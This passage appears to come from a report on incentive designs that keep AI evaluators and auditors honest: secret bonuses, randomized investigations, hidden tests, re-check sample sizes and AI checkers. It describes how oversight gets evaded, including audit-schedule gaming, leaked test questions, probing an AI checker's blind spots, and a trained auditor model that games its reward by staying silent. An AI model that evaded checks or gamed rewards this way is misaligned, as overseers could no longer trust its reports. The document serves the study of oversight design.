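Their solution compares evaluators who already have different secret incentives and face developers of the same kind. For example, suppose evaluators with bonuses of 5, 10 and 15 million file adverse reports on 10%, 14% and 22% of models. If the overseer moved some evaluators from the middle bonus to the extremes, half to each, and developers didn't react, those evaluators would report 16% of models instead of 14%. A small move in that direction reduces wrongdoing. If the middle group instead reported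 18%, the overseer should move evaluators towards the middle bonus. After either change, the overseer should let developers adjust before measuring again.

The method doesn't require anyone to verify a report, but it assumes that each evaluator responds only to its own incentive. That assumption could fail if evaluators resented the whole lottery, which might make all of them easier to bribe. The method would also need several thousand reports to tell 14% from 16% reliably, and an overseer of advanced AI models might receive a few dozen a year.

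### Giving the two sides different information

A secret bonus makes bribery less profitable, but some bribes still succeed. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) design payments under which no bribe of any size succeeds.

Suppose the developer and the evaluator both know that a model is dangerous, and a false "safe" is worth 20 million to the developer. Each must report "safe" or "dangerous" to the overseer, and both pay a heavy penalty if their reports differ. Before they report, the overseer tosses a coin to mark one of the two answers and tells only the evaluator which one. If both give the marked answer, the evaluator earns 25 million and the developer pays 48 million. Other fixed payments bring the average back to zero for each side.

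If the marked answer is "safe", the evaluator would lie without a bribe, but the developer would end up paying 48 million for a pass worth 20 million. If the marked answer is "dangerous", the evaluator loses its bonus by lying, so it wants at least 25 million. The developer doesn't know which answer is marked. If it offers less than 25 million, the evaluator accepts only when the marked answer is "safe", and the developer loses money. If it offers 25 million or more, the evaluator accepts in both cases, but the developer pays more than the pass is worth. The used-car market has a similar problem when a low price attracts only owners of bad cars, or "lemons".

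In the paper's model, this approach lets the overseer achieve, at no cost on average, anything it could achieve if the evaluator's findings were public. It works even with soft evidence, which made supervision useless in Tirole's framework.

The overseer has to commit to making the draw honestly, keeping the result from the developer and paying as promised. It has no reason to leak the result, since a leak would allow collusion, but it might be tempted to mark whichever answer costs it less. Von Negenborn and Pollrich suggest having a third party make the draw, or adjusting the fixed payments so that the overseer expects to pay the same whichever answer it marks.

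They also assume that a side deal can't depend on what the overseer later pays or charges. The example fails without this assumption, because the developer could promise the evaluator 30 million if no charge arrives, and the evaluator could promise the developer 30 million if one does. Only an evaluator whose bonus is on "dangerous" would accept, and that is the evaluator the developer wants. Smart contracts could enforce such a deal if the charge were public. The overseer can make the charge harder to see by settling many payments in one yearly sum.

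A bigger obstacle for AI is that honest developers also face the coin toss. An honest developer with a safe model would pay the 48 million charge half the time and receive a fixed payment of 24 million to offset it. A regulator would probably struggle to defend that in court. If the evaluator can't afford losses, the overseer can apply the bonus and the charge only rarely, but then the charge must be even larger.

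*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold 'em Poker*, a set of slides by Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023), proposes that the overseer deal the developer and the evaluator a private number each between 0 and 1. If the evaluator reports a fault that denies the developer a pass, and either player's number is at least twice the other's, that player wins a prize worth slightly more than the pass. Each player knows that a rival willing to settle for a bribe probably has a low number, so the rival's willingness makes the player more optimistic about winning the prize. As a result, they never agree on a bribe. With a pass worth 20 million, the prizes cost about 10 million on average, half as much as a known bonus large enough to stop every bribe.

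A trusted go-between could defeat this version by looking at both numbers and arranging a bribe only when neither side would win. Clausen and Stapenhurst therefore replace the "half" with a third random number known only to the overseer. Nobody can then tell who would win, and the average cost stays the same. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) later finds that a poker-like scheme is optimal and stops bribes whatever bargaining procedure the two sides use. In AI evaluation, though, the scheme would sometimes pay a prize to the developer of a dangerous model, which weakens the developer's reason to make the model safe.

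### Hiding who gave the warning

A developer can also silence an evaluator by threatening it. Suppose the overseer investigates only after receiving a private warning from the evaluator. Any investigation then proves that the evaluator gave a warning, so the developer can threaten to end the evaluator's access if an investigation begins. If the threat works, the developer never has to carry it out.

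*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) concludes that the overseer should sometimes investigate without a warning from the evaluator. Suppose prompting an investigation is worth 1 million to the evaluator, and the overseer investigates 80% of the time after a warning and never otherwise. The developer can keep the evaluator quiet by threatening to impose a loss of just over 1 million if there is an investigation. If the overseer also investigates 40% of the time when there is no warning, the threatened loss must exceed 2 million. The developer would also have to punish the evaluator 40% of the time when it had kept quiet, because the developer can't tell whether a warning prompted the investigation. Those punishments harm the developer if it needs evaluators to work with it.

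The evaluator's protection depends on the ratio between the rates of investigation with and without a warning. Investigating 40% of the time after a warning and 20% otherwise protects the evaluator as well as 80% and 40%, with half as many investigations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first bringing the rates close enough together that people start to complain, then raising both in proportion until complaints fall.

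Keeping the ratio fixed also lets the overseer learn from complaints it can't verify. If it doubles both rates and the share of evaluators giving warnings falls from 30% to 18%, misconduct has fallen by at least 12 percentage points among otherwise comparable developers. The overseer can't infer the amount of misconduct from the level of complaints under a single policy, because threats may have silenced everyone.

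The overseer can build the randomness into the way it collects warnings. An evaluator would privately choose "warning" or "no warning" on a machine that records an alert 80% of the time for "warning" and 40% of the time for "no warning". The overseer would investigate every alert without knowing whether the evaluator had chosen "warning". It could still estimate how common warnings are. If the machine recorded alerts in 48% of cases, about 20% of evaluators must have chosen "warning".

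British accounting offers suggestive evidence. Until about 2004, the country's Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only in response to complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began to investigate some companies without a complaint, and between 2005 and 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel think auditors may have felt safer reporting their clients once an investigation no longer implied that they had complained, but they call the case an anecdote with other possible explanations.

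Blurring the response also protects people who make false accusations. If investigations burden even honest developers, adding more can weaken the reward for behaving well. Deliberately ignoring one warning in five about a dangerous AI model would also be very hard to defend. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an overseer who cannot ignore warnings act on every one and blur its response only by also investigating some evaluations that brought no warning. To keep the two-to-one ratio, it would have to investigate half of all evaluations without a warning.

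None of this protects the author of a signed public report, but it is more useful for private warnings from embedded evaluators or a developer's employees. Random re-checks already help conceal such warnings, as long as the overseer makes the re-checks they prompt look like routine ones.

### Keeping the tests from the developer

An evaluator can sell the test questions to the developer, who then trains its model to pass them. The evaluator can accurately report that the model passed, and a re-check with the same questions would confirm the result without exposing the fraud. The developer may not even need a bribe if the evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can log every question and train the next model on them.

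*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies how developers learn from test tasks that an evaluator reveals over successive rounds. It doesn't model secret sales of tasks, but a sale causes the same damage faster than gradual disclosure. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might appear, which can include dangers the evaluator doesn't know about.

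Each round reveals some of the private tasks, so the evaluator has to choose between a precise score and a secret test. Suppose 400 tasks matter to society and a model can do 70% of them. A test of 20 tasks typically misses the true score by about 10 percentage points, and a test of four misses by about 23. But 20 tasks a round reveal much more. Under one set of assumptions about how the developer learns, Truong and colleagues limit the harm from its narrow preparation to

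m / (m + 400)

of a worst-case bound, where m is the number of tasks it has seen. After 20 rounds, the limit is 50% for the longer test and 17% for the shorter one.

Renewing the test makes some of the developer's knowledge of it outdated. If the evaluator shifts 10% of the test towards neglected areas each round, the limit for the 20-task test levels off at about a third, or at a fifth if the evaluator shifts 20%. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer can still learn which kinds of task to expect. The evaluator has to find out what its test neglects, for example from users' reports of failures.

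Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of eight skills. Over 200 rounds, the harm kept growing if the evaluator never renewed the test, but rose and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and renewed the test slowly, which the researchers say is the default for many public benchmarks. The simulation had no real developers, and renewal may be slower in practice. HELM, a collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

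An overseer could trace deliberate leaks by giving each evaluator different questions of equal difficulty. If a model scored 90% on one evaluator's 100 questions but 70% on the questions given to two others, luck would be unlikely to explain the gap. The overseer would still have to establish whether the evaluator sold its questions or the developer copied them from the evaluator's servers. Re-checks should include questions that the original evaluator has never seen.

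### What has to stay secret

| Secret | Who must not know | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's bonus or re-check rate | Developer | The evaluator shows the developer its contract |
| Which answer carries a bonus | Developer | The side deal depends on later payments |
| What a pass is worth | Evaluator | The developer discloses its finances or sales plans |
| Who gave a warning | Developer | The overseer investigates only after warnings, or someone leaks the name |
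| Who will evaluate the model, until the work starts | Developer | Only a few organisations can do the work, so random assignment like Gujarat's leaves little to guess |
| Which reports the overseer will re-check | Developer and evaluator | The overseer's staff pass on the list or take jobs with those they inspect |
| Which flaws are planted cases | Developer and evaluator | The developer helps to prepare them |
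| The test questions | Developer | The evaluator sells them, the developer logs them, or the evaluator renews them too slowly |

An evaluator with a high bonus would like to prove it to the developer, because that would justify a larger bribe. The developer can't rely on the evaluator's word, since an evaluator with a low bonus would make the same claim. The overseer should therefore avoid giving evaluators any document that proves the size of their bonus. Ortner and Chassang note that discretionary bonuses and promotions often don't appear in a contract, but that this discretion also lets the overseer abuse its power. An overseer might promise large secret bonuses and then give everyone a small one. Setting the total budget before dividing it among evaluators removes most of that temptation.

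The rules can be public. A developer can know that bonuses range from 0 to 20 million, as long as it doesn't know which one its evaluator has. If the overseer draws a new bonus for every evaluation, it can publish each one afterwards so outsiders can check that it kept its promises. It can't publish the names of people who gave warnings, or test questions it plans to use again.

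## Finding out how honest the evaluators are

Secrecy makes evaluators harder to bribe, but the overseer still doesn't know how many would take a bribe. Some arrangements work without that knowledge, while others fail if the overseer guesses wrong.

| What the overseer must know | Arrangements that depend on it | What happens if the overseer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on what the developer would pay | Bonuses, penalties and bonds large enough to defeat any bribe | The developer outbids the scheme |
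| That at least one evaluator is honest and competent | Letting any adverse report trigger an honest re-check | Every evaluator passes a faulty model and nothing triggers the re-check |
| That most evaluators are honest | Majority votes, and pay for scoring close to the group | Liars decide the result and honest evaluators lose money |
| How evaluators' errors are related | Treating several passes as separate evidence, and pay for agreement | The overseer mistakes one bribe or one blind spot for several confirmations |
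| The truth about a sample of cases | Re-checks and planted cases | Evaluators that recognise the sample build up a good record and lie elsewhere |

The overseer can estimate the ceiling from what a pass is worth to the developer's business. If an adverse report would delay a model by three months, and the model would earn $10 million a month, a pass is worth about $30 million, as in the invented example. If the delay would also cost the developer customers worth another $30 million, the bonus needed to stop a bribe rises from $8 million to $23 million. A high estimate protects better against bribery but raises the risk of extortion.

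One honest evaluator is enough only if that evaluator finds the fault. If 30% of evaluators are dishonest and an honest one finds 80% of serious faults, each evaluator has a 56% chance of finding and reporting a given fault. The chance that nobody reports it is 8.5% with three independent evaluators and under 2% with five.

Schemes that pay evaluators for agreeing with the group need an honest majority. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying evaluators for scoring close to the median, but keeping every score sealed until all of them are in. Sealing the scores stops evaluators from copying each other, but a dishonest majority can still agree on a score beforehand.

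### What a pass is worth when some evaluators lie

Suppose that one model in five is unacceptable. Honest evaluators fail 80% of the unacceptable models and 5% of the acceptable ones. Dishonest evaluators pass every model.

If all evaluators are honest, they will pass 800 out of every 1,000 models, and 40 of those 800 will be unacceptable. A pass therefore leaves a 5% risk that the model is unacceptable. If 30% of evaluators are dishonest, there will be 860 passes, 88 of them for unacceptable models, and the risk is about 10%. For any dishonest share d, the risk after one pass is

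(1 + 4d) / (20 + 5d).

If every evaluator is dishonest, this comes to 20%, the same as before anyone tested the model.

In this example, only honest evaluators file adverse reports, so 80% of the models that fail are unacceptable no matter what share of evaluators is dishonest. This would no longer hold if some evaluators invented failures to extort developers.

A second pass lowers the risk, but how much depends on whether the two evaluators' dishonesty is related. If 30% of evaluators are dishonest, the risk falls to about 5% when their dishonesty is independent, but only to about 8% when the developer always buys both evaluators or neither. In the second case, corrupt pairs handle 300 of the 1,000 models and pass them all, including 60 unacceptable ones. Honest pairs handle the other 700, and both members pass 511, of which about six are unacceptable. In total, about 66 of the 811 models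 that pass are unacceptable.

When the developer buys all the evaluators or none, further passes hardly reduce the risk and eventually raise it. Ten unanimous passes leave a risk of over 9%. At least one of ten honest evaluators would wrongly fail an acceptable model about 40% of the time, so unanimous passes are a sign that the developer has bought them all.

The overseer therefore needs to know what connects its evaluators, such as a shared owner, donor or client. Evaluators can also miss the same faults because they use AI tools built on the same model.

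An evaluator's pass rate is some evidence of its honesty. In this example honest evaluators pass 80% of models, so ten passes in a row would raise the probability that an evaluator is dishonest from 30% to about 80%. But if the evaluator's clients built only acceptable models, an honest evaluator would pass all ten 60% of the time, and the same record would raise the probability only to about 42%. The overseer can't tell which case applies without knowing how many of the models were unacceptable.

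Statistical methods can sometimes identify liars by comparing many evaluators' answers, without anyone knowing the right ones. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes one such method for people who label data. It allows the liars to coordinate, as long as they can't see the honest answers. Honest people must do better than chance, and their errors must be independent. They must also outnumber the square of the number of possible answers, which means at least five honest evaluators for "pass" or "fail" and at least 17 for four grades. An overseer with seven evaluators would have to know that five were honest before it could use the method to find the other two.

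### How many cases to check

Re-checks avoid most of these assumptions because they establish the truth about some cases. Suppose an evaluator falsifies one case in ten, and a re-check always reveals a falsified case. The chance that n randomly chosen re-checks all miss the fraud is 0.9 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 29. An overseer therefore needs 29 clean re-checks to be 95% confident that an evaluator falsifies fewer than one case in ten. The number of re-checks needed is roughly three divided by the rate of fraud. It takes 59 to rule out fraud in one case in 20 with the same confidence, and 299 for one in 100.

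If each case is a whole report, collecting this many would take too long. With an evaluator that issues six reports a year, the overseer would need almost five years to re-check 29, even if it re-checked every report. If it re-checked one in ten, it would need 48 years, and the evaluator's staff and methods would have changed long before then.

Measuring the rate of fraud takes even more cases than detecting it. Yang and colleagues give a conservative formula for how many observations an estimate needs. For an estimate within four percentage points with 80% confidence, the formula gives about 720, but they report 28.

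Planted cases give faster results because every one contains a flaw to find. In the example above, only 16% of models have a fault that an honest evaluator would report. A dishonest evaluator's pass therefore usually matches an honest one's report, and a re-check does not reveal the dishonesty. The two evaluators' reports differ far more often when a flaw has been planted.

Missing a single planted flaw is weak evidence of dishonesty, since honest evaluators miss one flaw in five. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is dishonest, one miss raises that to 68%, two to 91% and three to 98%. This assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. An evaluator that reports a planted flaw has shown that it looks for flaws and reports some of them, but it might still hide one for a large enough bribe.

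The overseer's own judgments can also make other people's ratings usable. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) considers a large group of raters, most of whom may be unreliable or working together. If under half are reliable, a dishonest group could imitate the honest raters' pattern of answers but apply it to the wrong items, and the ratings alone wouldn't show which group was honest. The paper shows that a few judgments by the overseer, even imperfect ones, are enough to choose a set of items almost as good as the best available. The number of judgments needed depends on the share of reliable raters and the accuracy required, but doesn't grow with the number of raters.

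This is encouraging for an overseer with many items to sort, such as thousands of small software tools for AI agents. It helps less with advanced models, because the overseer usually has to decide about one model at a time and has only a few evaluators. The overseer still needs to know roughly what share of the evaluators are reliable to work out how many judgments to make.

### Checking single test results

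One report can contain hundreds of test results, which gives the overseer a much larger sample. Suppose an evaluator reports results for 400 scenarios, 40 of them falsified. Re-checking 29 at random will expose at least one false result over 95% of the time. An evaluator that skipped most of its tests and made up the results would almost certainly fail this check.

A bribed evaluator is harder to catch, because it needs to change only the worst results. If it changed three of the 400, re-checking a random 29 would find at least one of them only 20% of the time. The overseer would have to repeat about 250 scenarios to raise that to 95%. It would be more effective for the overseer to focus on the results that decide whether the model passes. If 40 of the scenarios test whether the model helps with a pathogen, the overseer can repeat all 40 with little more work than the random sample takes.

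The overseer also learns little about an evaluator's other reports by repeating many results from one. An evaluator that sells one report in ten will look honest in the other nine, however many of their results the overseer repeats. To learn whether it can trust the evaluator with the next report, the overseer has to spread its checks over many reports, which again takes years.

An AI model can also give different answers to the same question, so a re-check that disagrees with the report doesn't prove fraud. If a model gives dangerous help in 30% of attempts, an honest evaluator and an honest checker who each try once will get different results 42% of the time. Scores on whole tests vary too. When Yang and colleagues ran models ten times each on HumanEval, a programming test, a single model's scores had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, larger than the 0.91-point standard deviation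 among the scores of the top ten models on the official leaderboard.

The overseer can avoid this problem by comparing the reported result with a log of the original run that the evaluator couldn't alter. If the log shows the model giving dangerous help and the report records a refusal, chance can't explain the difference. The only reason to repeat tests would be to find out whether the evaluator had tried hard enough.

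### Evaluators that behave well only on checked cases

All these sample sizes assume that the evaluator doesn't know which cases the overseer will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that knows when it will be audited. The company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and overstates it by five percentage points whenever it doesn't expect an audit.

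The company knew the schedule in advance, and none of the five audit policies tested caught it. One policy audited every remaining round after a suspicious result, but the company never produced a suspicious result.

Burnat and Davidson then kept a random schedule of four audits secret. In all 30 runs of the simulation, the audits caught a company that overstated its figure in every round. They also caught a company that tried to guess the schedule and reported honestly in the rounds when it expected an audit. That company had only one chance in 495 of guessing all four audits correctly.

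They also found that a company can hide a false figure by basing it on few cases. With 1,000 cases behind a report, the auditor treats a difference of more than about three percentage points as suspicious. With only 100 cases, chance alone could produce a difference of almost ten points, so an overstatement of five points goes unnoticed even in an audited round. A rule requiring at least 500 cases exposed the company at its first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report.

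The cheaters in the simulation are companies, not evaluators, and they follow fixed rules instead of weighing gains against penalties, so the simulation can't show how often anyone would cheat in practice. But an evaluator that knew the overseer's schedule could use both tricks, so the overseer should choose what to re-check after the reports are in and set a minimum number of test runs.

### Four levels of assurance

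Readers of an audit also need to know what the auditors took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company justifies. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work.

| Level | Typical work | Assumption about the developer | Assumption about the evaluators |
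|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing one system, with some internal information | Its statements are largely true | The organisation doing the work is honest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of tests, interviews and internal documents, including repeats of some of the company's own tests | It is not actively deceiving the evaluators, and the areas they sample are typical | The lead evaluator is honest |
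| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and records | It has not compromised the monitoring | At least one is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including checks of computer hardware and unannounced inspections | It may be trying to cheat and have large resources, but has no completely new method of evasion | Several teams work without shared dependencies |

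Brundage and colleagues don't state their assumptions about evaluators' honesty at the two lower levels, but these follow from who does the work. When one organisation runs the audit and draws the conclusions, a reader has to trust that organisation. The paper asks for more protection at AAL-2, including cooling-off periods and limits on how much an evaluator depends on one client.

At AAL-3, several evaluators take part, someone other than the developer pays them, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues still list collusion among several parties as something the audit might miss. AAL-4 adds rewards for whistleblowers and has attackers test the verification methods.

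An overseer can't yet get protection against a dishonest evaluator by asking for a higher level, because the levels that offer it are not available. When the paper appeared, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, AAL-2 by the middle of 2026, and the two higher levels possibly during 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Very roughly, they estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

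A more thorough audit also achieves much less when some evaluators are dishonest. Suppose deeper access lets honest evaluators catch 95% of unacceptable models instead of 80%. If all evaluators are honest, the chance that a model that passes is unacceptable falls from 5% to 1.3%. If 30% are dishonest, it falls only from about 10% to 8%, because a bribed evaluator will ignore whatever the extra access reveals. A bribed evaluator's report may even do more harm when it follows a deeper audit, since readers will trust it more.

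### Schemes that state how much dishonesty they tolerate

Some schemes are designed to withstand a stated share of dishonest evaluators. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) claim in *TRUST* that their scheme gives correct results even if 30% of its human evaluators are dishonest. The scheme checks the reasoning that AI models write out before answering. It divides this reasoning into segments and sends each one to computer programs, language models or human experts, who vote in secret. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the evaluator has deposited, and a segment needs about two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. In theory, the scheme can tolerate at most one-third of evaluators being dishonest, because a larger group could block a two-thirds majority.

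This guarantee assumes that the programs and language models are never dishonest, that evaluators' errors are independent, and that nobody corrupts an evaluator during a session. Its main theorem limits the chance that sound reasoning fails, but an overseer worried about bribery wants to limit the chance that unsound reasoning passes.

In the paper's example, a panel of five human experts has equal votes, so four must vote correctly to pass a sound segment. Honest experts are wrong 30% of the time, while dishonest ones make up 10% of the pool and always vote wrongly. Huang and colleagues say the panel will pass about 85% of sound segments, but their formula gives only 39%.

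If the dishonest share rises to the advertised 30%, the panel passes about 18% of sound segments. The same method gives about 20% for unsound ones, so the panel's approval is slight evidence that a segment is unsound. Much of the damage comes from honest mistakes. If honest experts never made any, a panel from the same pool would pass only 3% of unsound segments. Huang and colleagues expect humans to check only 5–10% of segments, and they report that the whole system coped with 20% corruption in tests. But the humans get the hardest and most consequential segments, which are the ones a bribe would target.

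A stated limit on the share of dishonest evaluators is useful only if the overseer knows that the real share is below it, and testing evaluators can help establish that. If the overseer tests nine evaluators chosen at random from a large pool and finds them all honest, it can be 95% confident that the dishonest share is below 30%. In a pool of seven, testing four would be enough. But establishing that even one evaluator is honest can take dozens of cases.

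The share also depends on the size of the bribe. In the main invented example, an evaluator that would refuse $3 million would accept $5 million. A clean record in routine evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will be honest when $30 million is at stake. Gujarat's audit firms were also more honest at some plants than at others. If the developer selects its own evaluator, even a pool with very few dishonest members is no protection, because the developer needs to find only one.

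An overseer that doesn't know what share of evaluators are dishonest should work with a range. In the Bayesian example, if anywhere from none to 60% might be dishonest, a model that passes one evaluation still carries a risk of between 5% and 15%. Estimating the share more precisely could take years, but having an honest checker re-check the same model is much quicker. If that checker, who also misses one fault in five, passes the model too, the risk falls to between about 1% and 4%. The risk would be only 5% even if all the original evaluators were dishonest, so an overseer with a limited budget should first secure a checker it can trust.

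## Using AI systems as evaluators

An AI system can repeat thousands of tests for far less than a team of specialists would charge, so it could make re-checks much more common. In the invented example, human checkers who find every hidden fault would have to re-check 30% of reports to remove the developer's reason to bribe anyone. An AI checker that re-checked every report would need to find only 30% of hidden faults to have the same effect.

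This calculation fails if the developer can learn which faults the AI checker misses. A developer can often get access to the same model and test it on its own system to find out. It can then bribe the human evaluator only in cases where the AI checker would miss the fault. Human checkers also have blind spots, but a developer can't find them by testing a copy of the checker.

Fees and fines affect a model only if someone turns them into a training signal that changes which reports it is likely to produce. But the organisation that runs the model responds to money, and it can change the model's instructions, discard a run with inconvenient results or switch to a weaker version. The overseer therefore still needs to apply the bonuses and penalties described earlier to that organisation.

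Reputation is a weaker restraint on a model than on a firm, because the model's operator can easily rename it or retrain it slightly. Copies of a model also tend to have the same weaknesses. If two human evaluators leave the same serious fault out of their reports, the overseer may suspect an agreement, but two AI evaluators might both miss it because they learned from similar data.

### Training one model to check another

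Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained two models with opposing jobs. The solver writes a computer program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. A separate set of tests then shows whether the program works.

The researchers first decided how much they valued each outcome. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone scores 1 point, a wrong program that the auditor catches scores 0.5, and a refusal to answer scores 0.1. A false alarm scores -0.3, and an undetected wrong program scores -1.

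The models train on a different set of rewards, which the researchers can adjust to get the outcomes they want. By default, the solver gains 1 for a correct program and loses 1 for a wrong one that the auditor catches. It gains 0.1 for declining or for a wrong program that the auditor misses. The auditor gains 1 for catching a bug and loses 1 for a false alarm. It gains 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program and loses nothing for staying silent about a wrong one.

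These defaults failed because, as the solver improved, the auditor had fewer bugs to catch and silence carried no risk. Partway through training, it was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Bova's rewards for catching unsafe companies fail in the same way.

A simplified version of the game shows why harsher penalties don't solve this. The solver and auditor are in balance when neither would gain by changing its behaviour, which happens when

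share of answers checked = solver's gain from a wrong answer / solver's penalty if caught

share of answers honest = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

Suppose the solver gains 0.4 from a plausible wrong answer and loses 2 if caught. At equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty cuts checking to 10% but doesn't change how often the solver is honest, because that depends on the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 1 for a catch and loses 0.1 for each check and 1 for a false alarm, 45% of answers are honest. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 increases that to 72.5%.

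Training does not reliably settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as the models learn. A controller chooses among eight reward tables, measures the results on fresh problems and favours the tables that have recently worked well. One table deducts 0.35 from the auditor's reward for staying silent about a wrong program and 1.25 for writing a test that misses the bug.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model, for 80 rounds. On 200 held-out problems, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. With either of two fixed reward tables, the final figure was about 60%, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, 56.75% of the solver's responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% after training with a simple fixed reward.

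Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the solver to attempt the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% when they forced it to attempt every problem. So it was declining the right problems, but it also solved fewer problems overall than the model with the simple fixed reward. Under the researchers' own point system, it scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the original model.

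Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, and they could always check a program by running it. Their results show that the choice of rewards can determine whether an auditor keeps working. But nobody in the experiment wanted the auditor to stay silent, so the results don't show that a trained auditor would resist a developer's attempts to influence it.

### Random review by a judge

Often no test can settle whether an answer is right. For these cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose adding a *judge*, such as a human expert, whose time is expensive. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. This share is chosen after the auditor has decided, and neither model knows which answers it includes. An auditor that never flags anything therefore can't hide every error. When random review exposes a missed error, both models can lose reward.

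Suppose the solver gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The auditor flags 80 of the wrong answers and 40 of the 900 right ones. The judge reviews those 120 and a random 10% of the other 880, which adds 88 answers, typically including two wrong ones. The judge has seen 208 answers and found 82 errors, so the solver's error rate appears to be 39%, when it is actually 10%.

To correct this, the overseer counts each randomly reviewed answer ten times, because it stands for ten answers that the auditor didn't flag. That gives 80 + 20 = 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The correction becomes unreliable if random review is rare. At a rate of 1%, each error found in random review counts as 100 errors, so the estimated error rate would be 8% if the judge found none and 18% if it found one. An overseer that re-checks every adverse report but only some clean ones needs the same correction when it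 estimates how many reports are false.

Random review also doesn't guarantee that cheating is unprofitable. In the example, 82% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones reach the judge. If the judge is correct 90% of the time, the solver loses reward for about 74% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty then has to be more than about 1.4 times what the solver gains from a wrong answer. If the auditor stopped flagging, only 10% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would reach the judge, and the penalty would have to be more than 12.5 times the gain.

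The experiments didn't include this arrangement. It also moves the problem of trust to the judge, since a developer that can buy the judge's verdicts can train both models to accept its errors.

### Grading an audit's independence

Most rules on independence concern who employs and pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, first published September 2026) presents a protocol that adds two questions for audits that involve AI agents: what the auditor runs on, and who could have altered the evidence it reads. Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 3.

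| Grade | Who appoints the auditor | What the auditor runs on | What evidence it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody separate, as the agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting as the audited agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, from another team | A different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Logs that the agent's provider controls |
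| 2 | The audited company, which hires an outside organisation | Another vendor's model and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with a right of access | No trained component in common, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware, which also reveal invented entries |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose this rule because somebody seeking an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one protection. If a company won't disclose what its model is built on, the second grade can't exceed 1.

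In one example, an AI agent compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports anything suspicious. The company's internal audit team checks this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The three grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit's overall grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate what share of the faults missed by the first agent would be reported. They assume that each agent misses one fault in ten, and that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the first. The second agent therefore catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. If the audit team reports 60% of these, 5.9% of the first agent's missed faults are reported. The audit finds none of the cases in which an operator has rewritten the logs, because ordinary logs don't show the change.

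Suppose instead that the company hires an outside firm, which uses another vendor's model and a program that matches the documents by fixed rules. The firm also has tamper-evident records from protected hardware. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the audit gets a 2. For the kinds of fault that are hardest to find, the auditor catches 85.9% of those the agent missed and reports 90% of what it catches, so 77.3% of the missed faults are reported.

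Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these values rather than measuring them. Within the ranges they consider plausible, the 5.9% could be from 2% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out bribery. A developer able to offer 20 million might cut the outside firm's chance of reporting a fault from 90% to 10%, and then only 8.6% of faults would come to light. The paper's finding that a different model can be worth more than an outside auditor is therefore a poor guide when bribery is the main worry.

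The overall grade can also be misleading. In the same calculation, an internal team with an independent model and the best records gets a grade of 1 but reveals 51.6% of the hardest faults, while an audit with a 2 on all three questions gets a higher grade and reveals only 45.8%. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades.

Using models from several vendors helps less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two. They therefore want a conventional program, or another check that involves no trained model, for the facts that matter most.

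A record can be authentic and tamper-proof but still incomplete. One verification company kept digital fingerprints of documents at 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the document. A fingerprint of half a document is evidence only about that half. The protocol therefore calls for auditors to state what each important record covers and leaves out.

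### Scoring judges by shared information

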